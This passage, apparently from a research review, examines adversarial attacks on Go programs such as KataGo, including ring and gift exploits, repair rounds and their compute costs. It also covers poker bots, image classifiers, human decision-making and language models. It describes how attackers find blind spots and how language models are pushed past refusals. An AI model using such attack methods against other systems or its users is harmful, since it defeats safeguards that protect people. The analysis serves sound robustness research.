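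The announcement names no major opening line that the new search refuted. This is roughly what one would expect from a champion that is not an expert, which would play the main lines reliably but make serious errors in side variations. The newer evaluations aren't exact solutions either, so the revision can't be used to calculate an error rate. But it shows that KataGo's search had been badly wrong about some positions, even after far more analysis than it gets in a game and on a board with less than a quarter as many points as the full-size one.

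### Poker programs that left AlphaZero's method aside

In poker, researchers can measure exploitability directly. Players in no-limit hold'em can bet any amount they have, which makes the game far too big for the method that solved the limit version. For years, the best programs computed an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each of the opponent's bets to the nearest allowed size. Programs based on simplified games have beaten human experts. Polaris won a match against professionals at limit hold'em in 2008, and Libratus, which also did new calculations during play, beat four leading no-limit players in 2017.

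Lisý and Bowling (2017), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested several leading no-limit programs, though not those two. Their attacker knows the program's strategy and tracks which hands the program could be holding. At each decision, it picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. This crude method needs little computation, yet it won more than three big blinds per hand. A player who folds every hand loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, because the forced bets alternate between half a big blind and a whole one.

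Strong programs that did not learn by AlphaZero-style self-play had enormous gaps, which an attacker who knew the strategy could find with little effort. This is some of the best evidence for the bounded-agent explanation, because limited memory and computation forced the designers to simplify the game. But poor coverage could also explain the gaps, because the programs had never dealt with most of the bets an opponent could make. When Bowling and colleagues had enough computation to cover the whole game of limit hold'em, the gap almost disappeared.

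## What changed when Go programs were given new data, opponents, networks and search

Exact solutions show where a program errs, but not whether an opponent can force the error or how hard it is to find. To learn that, someone has to change one thing about a Go program and attack it again. Since late 2022, KataGo's developers and several research groups have changed the training data, opponents, network type and amount of search. The most important results come from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker retrains after the change, because every repaired program quickly learned to beat the old adversary.

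### Starting games from ring positions

In mid-December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. If narrow self-play caused the blind spot, this should have greatly reduced it, because KataGo was now practising positions that its own games had lacked. If repairs are only ever local, KataGo should have learned to handle the rings it practised and not much else.

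The repair largely stopped the original adversary, but further training let the adversary win again. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits, and only 119 of 2,050 at a single visit. Wang and colleagues then trained it for another 1,155 days of V100 time against the repaired networks. It won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5 per cent of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing rings, but in a slightly different way.

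Five months of practice on so few positions was not much training, so this result alone is weak evidence against the self-play explanation. Tseng and colleagues therefore attacked two later networks that had more than twice as much of this training. A retrained ring adversary won 65 per cent of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May its win rate had fallen to 3 per cent. The researchers then retrained the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network against the May 2024 one. After just 293 more processor-days, it won 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, a thousand times as much search as KataGo needs to be superhuman.

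The retraining had taken 1,098 processor-days against the December network, so the extra ring positions did not visibly make the attack harder. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the earlier run was slow because it had gone through a long series of intermediate victims and settled on a narrow pattern that was hard to improve. That seems plausible, since the later adversary also beat the December network more often at 65,536 visits.

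KataGo had practised rings for well over a year, and it still lost to variants that Tseng and colleagues consider no harder for a human. Someone who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all, because it is usually enough to capture the adversary's weak group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. These losses are harder to explain by self-play than losses to a completely new trick would have been, since KataGo would not have been trained on a new trick.

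Wu gave his explanation in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of these experiments. Rings can be large or small, solid or loosely connected. The stones inside may be alive, dead or unsettled, and the ring may be racing to capture an outside group. These features combine, so even ten independent yes-or-no features would give 1,024 kinds of ring. Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play covers them fairly well. What KataGo learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings, and rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn about them separately. Wu expects any one adversary to find one or two of the many flaws and then keep exploiting them.

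Wu's account partly supports both explanations. Self-play produces too few rings, as the self-play explanation holds. But amateurs have also seen very few rings, and they manage by applying what they know about ordinary groups. KataGo's main failure was generalising so little from the rings it did see, and training on more rings makes up for this only if someone can supply most kinds of ring.

### A gift of two stones

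Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses in KataGo unrelated to rings. They trained another adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack. The new adversary learned what they call the gift attack.

In this attack KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but here that would recreate an earlier board position, which the superko rule forbids. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then comes back to life, and KataGo loses. The adversary won 91 per cent of its games at 512 visits, though it did much worse against deeper search. KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives an input that marks the moves they forbid.

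Wu's explanation, in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, is that superko makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions. The adversary's shape of stones turns up reasonably often in ordinary games, but the moves come in a different order, which makes the gift harmless. Wu found that the network's raw estimates in the critical positions stayed the same when the superko rule changed, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the rule.

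This looks like a clear case of the premise that training settles on a simple rule when exceptions are rare. KataGo had seen the shape, but nearly all the examples supported a rule that fails in this case. A program that learned from human games would have much the same problem, because superko hardly ever matters in those games either.

Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the gift positions, so the weakness had probably existed for years before an adversary found it. After the developers added gift positions to the training data, the same adversary lost all 200 of its games against the May 2024 network. The retrained attack on that network used rings, so it does not show whether a new version of the gift would have worked.

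### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Because a few hand-picked positions cannot cover much, Tseng and colleagues trained a victim and an adversary in turns, starting from the June 2022 KataGo network and the original ring adversary. In each round, the victim trained until it had learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved victim. The victim played 18 per cent of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

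If blind spots come from self-play, training against an adversary should work better than training on hand-picked positions, because the adversary searches for exactly the positions that self-play misses. After several rounds, finding a new attack should take much more compute. If every bounded learned agent has blind spots, each repair should leave another attack that takes little compute to find.

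Defending against a known attack took much less compute than training the attacker. Over nine rounds, the victim's training took 282 processor-days, while the adversary's took 5,114, about 18 times as much. At 256 visits, each new victim was soon winning more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it trained on, and it kept beating all the earlier adversaries. This counts against the idea that the network forgets old defences as it learns new ones, although the victims were helped by training data that still included the games from every previous round.

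The ninth adversary still won 42 per cent of its games against the final victim at 65,536 visits. To test a newcomer, the researchers trained another adversary that had not played the intermediate victims. It won 81 per cent of its games at 512 visits after using less than 5 per cent of the victim's compute. At 256 visits it was winning most games after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary did against undefended KataGo. Nine rounds of defence therefore gave no visible protection against a new adversary at 256 visits.

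The defence did help when KataGo searched more. The fresh adversary won only 4 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, whereas the original adversary had beaten undefended KataGo 97 per cent of the time. A second fresh adversary, which opened each game by passing several times, won 91 per cent at 512 visits and 5 per cent at 4,096. Both fresh adversaries had stopped improving. These results are some evidence for the self-play explanation, but Tseng and colleagues warn against concluding much from a plateau. The original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred processor-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

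All nine adversaries used rings. The rings differed in size, position and the group they enclosed, which was very large in the second round and almost as small as possible in the ninth. These differences are minor to a human, but the victims had to learn them as new problems.

A defender of the self-play explanation could object that this training was still narrow. The adversaries all descended from one ancestor, and in several middle rounds they got stuck and could beat the victim only when it searched very little. More than four fifths of the victim's games were still self-play. The experiment therefore shows that this amount of opposition is not enough, but it doesn't show what training against twenty unrelated adversaries would achieve.

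Training for robustness may also reduce ordinary strength, as the bounded-agent explanation would suggest. In preliminary tests, the victim often became much weaker when a fifth or more of its training data came from games against the adversary. The final victim was about 107 rating points weaker than the KataGo network it started from. But the researchers had switched off several features of KataGo's normal training to simplify the experiment, so the lost strength doesn't prove that the network had run out of capacity.

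### How much the attacks cost

The table gives the main results from Tseng and colleagues. The fifth column shows the total compute used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it was developed from. The last column shows only the compute used in the final stage of training, against the victim named in the row or closely related systems.

| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits | Adversary wins | Total compute, as share of victim's | Final stage only |
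|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 4.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 3.3% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | 5% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| After nine rounds | ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% | 3.6% |
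| After nine rounds | fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% | 4.4% |
| Transformer | retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% | 73% |

The original attack's training compute is given here as 10 per cent of KataGo's, while Wang and colleagues put it at 14 per cent. The percentages differ because the first is based on an estimate of 21,681 processor-days for KataGo's training, and the second on an estimate of at least 15,881.

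An attacker who simply repeats the victim's training gets an equally strong program, which wins half its games, so 100 per cent of the victim's training compute is the natural ceiling for a 50 per cent win rate. The ordinary June 2022 KataGo is an even better comparison for the nine-round victim. It took 77 per cent as much compute to train as the victim, and beats it in 66 per cent of games when both use 4,096 visits. The ninth adversary wins 59 per cent at that setting, with about a third of the compute used to train KataGo, or 26 per cent of the victim's. This is a much less impressive result than the 42 per cent at deep search suggests on its own.

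The last column is more relevant to someone attacking KataGo today, because the old adversaries already exist and anyone can build on them. By that measure, attacking KataGo did not get harder between 2023 and 2024. These rows are not a reliable basis for a trend, since the researchers were also getting better at training adversaries, and the win rates and search settings vary. But if ring positions in the training data had been making attacks much harder, some sign of it should have appeared by May 2024.

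### Replacing the convolutional network

Wu attributed the programs' failure against the ring to scarce data combined with convolution, in which a network passes information only between neighbouring points. Every program then known to fall for the ring used convolution. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which divides the board into two-by-two patches and lets each patch use information from any other directly. The program learned only from self-play, so it could not have inherited the weakness from KataGo's games.

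The program is estimated to have reached top human level at 32,768 visits and passed it at 65,536. It won two of three games against professionals. It lost 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits against a retrained ring adversary. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits without any retraining, far more often than would be expected of a player that loses to amateurs.

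The transformer has the same gap, which counts strongly against convolution as the sole cause. Limits on size and computation imply that a transformer will have gaps, but they give no reason to expect the same gap in such a different network. A shared source of data does give a reason, because self-play produces few rings whichever network is playing.

The researchers switched to a larger network twice during training. Each new network started from random settings and trained first on the smaller network's recorded games. The program's vulnerability to the ring dropped with each switch, then rose quickly as the new network learned from the old games. So the blind spot came back with the data, and a larger network did not prevent it. As training continued, the program became both stronger and more vulnerable. A convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison followed the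 same pattern, but became vulnerable at a somewhat lower level of skill.

The transformer lost to ring attacks even on 13-by-13 boards and misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, so the problem is probably not just that its 16 layers were too few to follow a ring across a large board. It also hadn't reached the limit of what a network of its size can learn, since one of the same size trained on KataGo's games ended up about 277 rating points stronger. Tseng and colleagues still allow that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, might avoid the weakness.

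The result is weaker evidence that these attacks need little compute. The transformer had trained for only 563 processor-days, less than 3 per cent of KataGo's total. Retraining an existing adversary against it took 409 processor-days, or 73 per cent of the transformer's own training compute, which is a lot by the standard of the other rows. The result shows that an opponent can steer the transformer into rings, but not how a fully trained transformer would compare with KataGo.

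### Networks that learned from human games

The transformer experiment changed the network and kept self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two 19-by-19 Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. One network mixed convolutional and transformer layers. The other was purely convolutional, which made it roughly the opposite of the transformer experiment, since it kept the type of network and removed self-play.

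The researchers took 24 positions from the original adversary's games in which a ring was already on the board. Each network played on from these positions against that adversary, for 720 games in all. The convolutional network lost 70 per cent of its games and the mixed network lost 24 per cent. In one example from Ju and colleagues, the convolutional network rated the ring as safe when it was about to die.

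Although this was not the study's purpose, it showed that a network that had never played itself misjudged rings much as KataGo does. Rings are rare in human games too, so this is what we would expect if rarity causes the blind spot. Self-play therefore isn't necessary for the blind spot, and the self-play explanation has to become a more general claim about narrow data.

The study's games began with the ring in place, so they measure error but provide little evidence about whether the adversary could have steered these networks into that position. Both networks were also far weaker than today's KataGo, and a weak player can lose a difficult position simply because it is weak. The convolutional network won 54 per cent of its games against early, small KataGo networks.

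The mixed network scored better than the other network although both had the same data, so the type of network may matter to a degree. But the researchers did not retrain the adversary against the mixed network, and the repaired KataGo networks also did very well against old adversaries before losing to new ones.

### Searching millions of positions

If blind spots persist because the program has too little computation, more search should remove them. It is less clear what more search should do if self-play is the cause, because the search relies on the same network's mistaken evaluations until it looks far enough ahead to reach the actual loss.

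Wang and colleagues let undefended KataGo examine far more positions than anyone would in practice. The ring adversary's win rate fell from 97 per cent at 4,096 visits to 82 per cent at one million and 72 per cent at ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each. The true rate could plausibly be between about 69 and 91 per cent at one million visits and between 58 and 84 per cent at ten million, so the drop between them may be chance. Ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware. ELF OpenGo, a superhuman program from Facebook, used about a hundredth as much search in its matches against professionals.

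Search helped more after KataGo had trained on rings. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 65,536 visits cut the retrained adversary's win rate from 65 to 27 per cent against the December 2023 network, and from 75 to 56 per cent against the May 2024 one. The same increase cut the ninth adversary's win rate against the nine-round victim from 59 to 42 per cent. A network that has partly learned to handle rings probably gives the search better moves to start from.

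The gift attack and the two fresh adversaries became much less effective when the victim searched a few thousand visits. Wu points out that the gift takes only two or three moves to play out, so a modest search can find it. The attacks could succeed without the adversary's slight advantage in search, 600 visits to the victim's 512. When Tseng and colleagues cut the adversary to 64 visits, it still won between 55 and 91 per cent of games, depending on the attack. With no search, it won between 13 and 29 per cent.

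Tseng and colleagues found that a defended victim needs more search to beat the strongest ring attacks than to beat a copy of itself that searches a fixed amount, even though the adversary that uses them is a terrible Go player. More computation shrinks the gap, as the bounded-agent explanation predicts, but it takes an absurd amount, given that a simple routine can count a ring's liberties in an instant. This suggests that the missing knowledge matters more than the amount of computation.

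### Weaknesses that programs share, and two that closed

The ring also works against Go programs other than KataGo. Without retraining, the original adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, both built independently of KataGo. Its search wrongly assumed that these opponents would move like KataGo. A human expert on the research team also beat Leela Zero by hand at 100,000 visits. According to Wang and colleagues, other people have since used the ring against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

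A separate team, Timbers and colleagues (2022), also attacked a private copy of AlphaZero, but their attack doesn't show that AlphaZero had the same blind spot.

Such agreement between programs suggests a common cause, but the programs have too much in common for the agreement alone to identify it. They all learned by self-play (presumably including the closed commercial ones) and used convolution and the same kind of search. They also play the same game, in which large rings are rare whoever is playing. The transformer shows that convolution isn't necessary for the blind spot, and the network trained on human games casts doubt on self-play as the cause. Neither result rules out the rarity of large rings in Go.

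Two older weaknesses proved fixable. The hand-designed input to KataGo's network dealt with the ladder. The other weakness was the Flying Dagger, a long and very complicated corner opening. KataGo now starts about 14 per cent of its self-play games from custom positions that rarely come up otherwise, which taught it, among other things, to play the Flying Dagger properly.

The transformer program trained without these custom positions because its makers had no access to them. It lost one of its three games against professionals, and Tseng and colleagues blamed the loss largely on a weakness that early versions of KataGo had also had. That would fit the self-play explanation if the custom positions have since fixed the weakness in KataGo, but one game is not enough evidence that they did. The retrained adversaries could have used ladders or the Flying Dagger against KataGo, but they won with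 rings and gifts instead.

The difference between these cases may simply be size. Developers can cover the Flying Dagger because it is one opening, though it has many branches, and they can use a short routine to work out whether a ladder succeeds. Rings come in too many kinds to list, and KataGo receives no input that marks them. It would be interesting to test whether a hand-made input that counts a ring's liberties would end the ring attacks. If it did, supporters of the bounded-agent explanation would still have to show that other such large families exist and that attackers can find them as easily.

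### The case against self-play and the missing experiment

Tseng and colleagues conclude that, with convolution ruled out, self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that only plays opponents of the same strength that reason the same way may stop exploring and settle on a method of judging groups that fails when they form rings. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously attribute the shared weakness to either AlphaZero-style training or deep learning in general. This fits the evidence better. Every program they tested used self-play, so their experiments could not show whether self-play was the cause.

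None of these experiments attacked a strong Go program trained without self-play. Ju and colleagues came closest, but the network they used was not strong. A program that learns only from human games may never get strong enough for a fair comparison, and one that learns from KataGo's games would probably copy KataGo's blind spots, as the larger transformers did from the smaller ones.

Training against a varied population is more promising. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues suggest it but do not try it. One version, policy-space response oracles, adapts the double oracle algorithm by training each new strategy instead of computing an exact best reply. DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar used a league that included agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. DeepNash, which plays the board game Stratego, instead changes the learning rule so that self-play moves towards an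 equilibrium. Stratego's game tree is about $10^{175}$ times larger than Go's, so the size of Go's game tree alone does not rule out the method.

A decisive experiment would be to train a program to KataGo's level with one of these methods and then search for new attacks on it. If every successful attack took nearly as much compute as training the program, the self-play explanation would have passed its hardest test. If an attacker still succeeded with a tenth of the compute, its supporters' main remaining defence would be that the population was too small. The compute required is an obstacle, since finding attacks already took up most of the budget in the nine-round experiment.

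Tseng and colleagues also propose letting a program keep learning while it is in use, so that it could respond to an attacker who is still searching for a weakness. This might protect the program in practice without showing what causes its blind spots, because all of them could still be there at any given moment.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. In 2026 KataGo's developers released networks built on transformers. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, these play much better at the same amount of search and misread fewer complicated fights. This reverses the earlier finding that transformers were weaker than convolutional networks at Go. But fewer misreadings in ordinary games are little evidence of better play around circular groups, because the earlier networks were also superb in ordinary games. In the Go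 Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu still lists circular groups among the things that Go programs struggle with. Retraining the attack against the new networks would show whether a strong transformer resists it better than the lightly trained one did, but the role of self-play would remain as uncertain as before.

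## Gaps in agents that were not trained by self-play

Nobody has yet attacked a strong Go program that learned without self-play, so testing whether every learned agent has gaps means looking outside Go. Image classifiers, people and language models all became good at hard tasks without self-play, and researchers have attacked all three.

These results bear on the question only if the failures are of the same kind as KataGo's. KataGo faced a legal position, tried to win, and badly misjudged its chances. Image classifiers mostly fail because an attacker has altered the input by adding a pattern that no camera would produce. The usual complaint about language models is that an attacker can get them to do something their developers trained them to refuse, and they may do it very well. That is a serious problem, but it is weak evidence that a limited agent can't master a hard task.

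### Image classifiers

Much of the research on image classifiers uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. In the standard test, an attacker may shift each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, a change people usually hardly notice. An ordinary network that recognises about 95 per cent of the untouched pictures misclassifies every attacked one. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures that the training procedure has just attacked. This resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, except that the attack adapts at every training step.

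Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far this defence can go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial pictures. With the best possible pictures, their formula for the network's error is

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

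where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. More parameters and more pictures shrink the first two terms, but $E$ remains. Using such formulas to choose the sizes, they trained a network that classified 73.71 per cent of attacked pictures correctly, about 3 points above the previous record. They predict that accuracy levels off near 90 per cent. Getting there would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. That is up to a billion times what their best networks needed.

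These figures give a rough idea of the exponent $a$, which measures how fast errors shrink as training grows. If a billionfold increase in training cuts the share of successful attacks from 26 to 10 per cent, $a$ is about 0.05. The attacker would then need hardly any more effort, while the defender would need vastly more training. At the current error rate, an attacker who tries pictures at random needs about four on average.

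Part of the shortfall arises because the attack changed some pictures so much that their original labels no longer fit. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong, and they often got them wrong too. Assuming they would have recognised all the others, their average accuracy was 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that 727 of the pictures no longer fitted their labels. In 39 per cent of those, the network and most of the judges agreed on a wrong answer, so the attack had in effect turned a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Without the 727, the network scores 79.49 per cent and people score 96.46 per cent.

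A gap of 17 points therefore remains, and $a$ is still only about 0.08. But the attacker designed the changes to fool the network, and the people only looked at the results. Nobody knows how people would do against an attacker who could test millions of changes on them.

The record was still standing two years later. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. The 98 CIFAR-10 models that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the same leaderboard for this attack all date from 2018 to 2024. Researchers may have moved on to other tests. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the changes an attacker may make are usually limited to half the size. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a network with about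 a billion parameters that reached 71 per cent there, over 10 points better than earlier ones. It also quotes the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said in 2024 that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Going from 0 to more than 70 per cent is progress, but the attacks still take very little compute compared with the training.

Most of these networks learned from one narrow collection, so a supporter of the self-play explanation could blame poor coverage here too. Networks trained on much broader data provide a better test. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 vision models with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They distorted pictures with changes such as masks, colour shifts and artistic styles, without using information about the models' internals. A tenfold increase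 in data was associated with a fall of about 3.2 percentage points in the share of pictures that models classified correctly before distortion but wrongly after it. On the fitted line, that share falls from about 36 per cent for the smallest training set to 23 per cent for the largest, which has 18,000 times as many images. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a fall of 13.4 points. Larger models also tended to have more data, so the two effects are hard to separate, but the comparison gives little reason to think that only breadth of data matters.

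The same researchers trained a network on masked pictures to see how well it would generalise. It learned to cope with new shapes of mask but not with new colours. Much the same happened when KataGo trained on rings. Six people who took a similar test scored above 93 per cent even with the heaviest masks.

The best model in that comparison belonged to the DINOv2 family, which was trained without labels on a large curated collection of images. The distortions fooled it only 10.3 per cent of the time. *Dithering Defense* (2026) reports adversarial attacks on three undefended models from the same family, with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. Under every attack, all three scored below 1.6 per cent at finding matching photographs. So a model can resist a wide range of ready-made distortions and still fail against one computed to fool it, much as the repaired KataGo networks beat the old adversary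 but lost to a retrained one.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, approached the question from the other side. They started from random noise and changed it until a network was confident that it showed, say, a cat. They repeated this many times and measured how varied the accepted pictures were, using

$$d=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

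where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the pictures along direction $j$. If the pictures vary equally in $k$ directions and not at all in the rest, $d$ equals $k$. Real photographs of one CIFAR-10 class gave about 10. For an ordinary network, the accepted pictures gave about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. In other words, the network accepts almost every kind of variation, and most of what it calls a cat looks like noise. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a narrower range, but even the best gave about 250.

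CLIP, a model trained on a huge and varied set of captioned images, did no better. Pictures it matched very confidently to a phrase gave more than 135,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for real photographs, and a gibberish phrase gave the same result as "a photo of a bedroom". This is some of the best evidence that broad data alone does not close such gaps. But classifiers are not trained to recognise noise, so a classifier that labels noise as a cat may not be bad at recognising cats.

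Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, avoided that problem by using pictures that people recognise. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two of four highly robust ImageNet classifiers confidently labelled differently. One might label a picture a lion and the other a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, while each classifier predicted it only 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time on the pictures made with that classifier.

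Those last figures had to average 50 per cent however good the classifiers were, because whenever two classifiers give opposite answers and a person must pick one of them, exactly one classifier agrees with the person. The figures do show that none of the four did noticeably better than the others. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent.

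This is the closest that image research comes to showing lost competence, because these are whole pictures of recognisable things with no hidden pattern added. It shows that the classifiers make errors that an automatic search can find. It doesn't support the steering claim, because the attacker supplies the picture and has no resisting opponent to steer.

### People

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan attacked human decision-making in much the same way that Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), they fitted a small neural network to records of people doing a simple task, froze it, and trained an adversary against it. They then ran the adversary against new volunteers.

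In one task, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a happy or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it assigned the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose it. The 157 volunteers picked the target 70 per cent of the time. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got the network fitted to people to pick the target only 58 per cent of the time, so a good attack depended on the particular victim, as in Go.

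In a second task, people had to press a key when a common shape appeared and hold back when a rare one did. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared. It raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

The third task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could hand some of it to a partner. The experimenters tripled the amount handed over, and the partner chose how much to return. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible as the partner repaid generously at first, cut its repayments once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than an adversary trained to make the outcome fair.

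Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether image changes that fool neural networks also affect human perception, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, people viewed two altered versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Each version differed from the original by at most 16 brightness steps, and sometimes by only 2. People chose the version that the networks favoured more often than chance, by about 4 percentage points in one experiment and 6 in the other two. One experiment used the same pattern flipped left to right as a control, so its effect did not come merely from added noise.

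In a further experiment with stronger changes, 38 people saw each picture only briefly. Their error rate was between 4 and 9 percentage points higher than with a flipped pattern. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks on several other kinds of adversarial image fell to near chance once the experimenters controlled for superficial clues such as colour. The effect is probably real but small for the subtle changes that Veerabadran and colleagues used.

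| Agent and measure | Ordinary conditions | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo at 4,096 visits: games lost to a player weaker than an amateur | almost 0% | 97.3% |
| People: choices of the target square | 50% | 70% |
| People: errors in 350 key-press trials | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| People: choices of the version that networks favour | 50% | about 54 to 56% |

None of the human results is nearly as severe as a near-certain loss at Go, and most are not mistakes. Preferring the square that has been paying out is sensible, given what the adversary let the person see. When neither version of a photograph shows a cat, the question of which looks more like a cat has no correct answer. Both are cases of changed input. The key-press errors are real lapses, but there were very few of them. The trust game is the best parallel to the ring in Go, since the adversary made only moves that any partner could make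 and profited from what people chose to do. Even there, people had good reason to trust a partner who had been repaying them.

The human results are also weak evidence that people lack blind spots, because the attackers had limited access to their targets. Wang and colleagues could run the frozen KataGo as often as they liked. Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a stand-in, and the effect shrank from 76.4 per cent on the stand-in to 70 per cent on real people. A person can't be reset after every game. People therefore fit the prediction that an opponent can exploit any learned agent to some degree, but nobody has shown in them the large, low-effort and repeatable exploitation that made the ring surprising.

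### Language models

Language models begin by learning to predict the next word of text, most of it written by people, which is very different from self-play. Attackers can still make these models fail with little effort, although the type of failure varies. This suggests that narrow self-play is not the only cause of such weaknesses.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's size affects its resistance to attack. Two of the researchers had also worked on the attacks against KataGo. The team gave models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters simple classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and attacked them by adding text that did not change the right answer. Size helped on only some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than a fifth of the time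 against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference.

Howe and colleagues then trained the models against attacks and compared the compute used by each side. Suppose the defender uses compute $D$ for this training, and the compute an attacker needs for a given success rate grows in proportion to $D^{s}$. If $s$ is 1, the attacker's success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. They found $s$ below 1 at every model size they studied, so doubling both sides' compute would raise the attacker's success rate.

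This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the exponent $a$, because in the simple model the effort needed for an attack also grows in proportion to $D^{a}$. The bounded-agent explanation predicts a value between 0 and 1. However, $D$ here covers only the training against attacks, which was tiny compared with the models' original training. Larger models also started from a better position. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model could eventually take more effort than defending it.

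Giving a language model more thinking time is roughly like giving KataGo more visits. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI gave o1-preview and o1-mini more time to reason, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic alongside misleading text, the attacker's success rate often fell towards zero as thinking time grew. This is a better result than KataGo achieved against the ring with ten million visits.

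Thinking longer did not reliably help the model on requests that tested a safety policy. Human graders often disagreed about whether an answer broke the policy, and in some settings more thinking did not reduce the attacker's success. Such failures have no counterpart in Go, where the rules settle who won. In a few experiments, the attacker did better at first as the model thought longer, apparently because the model needed some computation to do what the attacker wanted. This suggests that the attack bypassed a rule, because more ability should not help the attacker when a failure comes from lost competence.

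Later work found limits to the benefit. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that smaller open models also become more robust when they think longer, but that the effect reverses if the attacker can see their reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues that extra thinking helps most when a model is already fairly robust and the attacked inputs resemble its training data. Deeper search likewise helped KataGo more against rings after it had trained on some. All these models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so the attack success rates are out of date, but the relation between training and search may well hold for longer.

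### Self-play in language-model training

Self-play and training on broad data are becoming harder to separate, because developers now use self-play to improve models that first learned from human text. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a single model both to put bugs into real software and to repair them. They checked the repairs by running the software's tests. After training, the model scored 10.4 and 7.8 points higher on two standard software repair benchmarks, and it stayed ahead of a version trained on bug reports and tests written by people.

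The bug-writer's reward depended on $s$, here the share of attempts in which the repairer succeeded:

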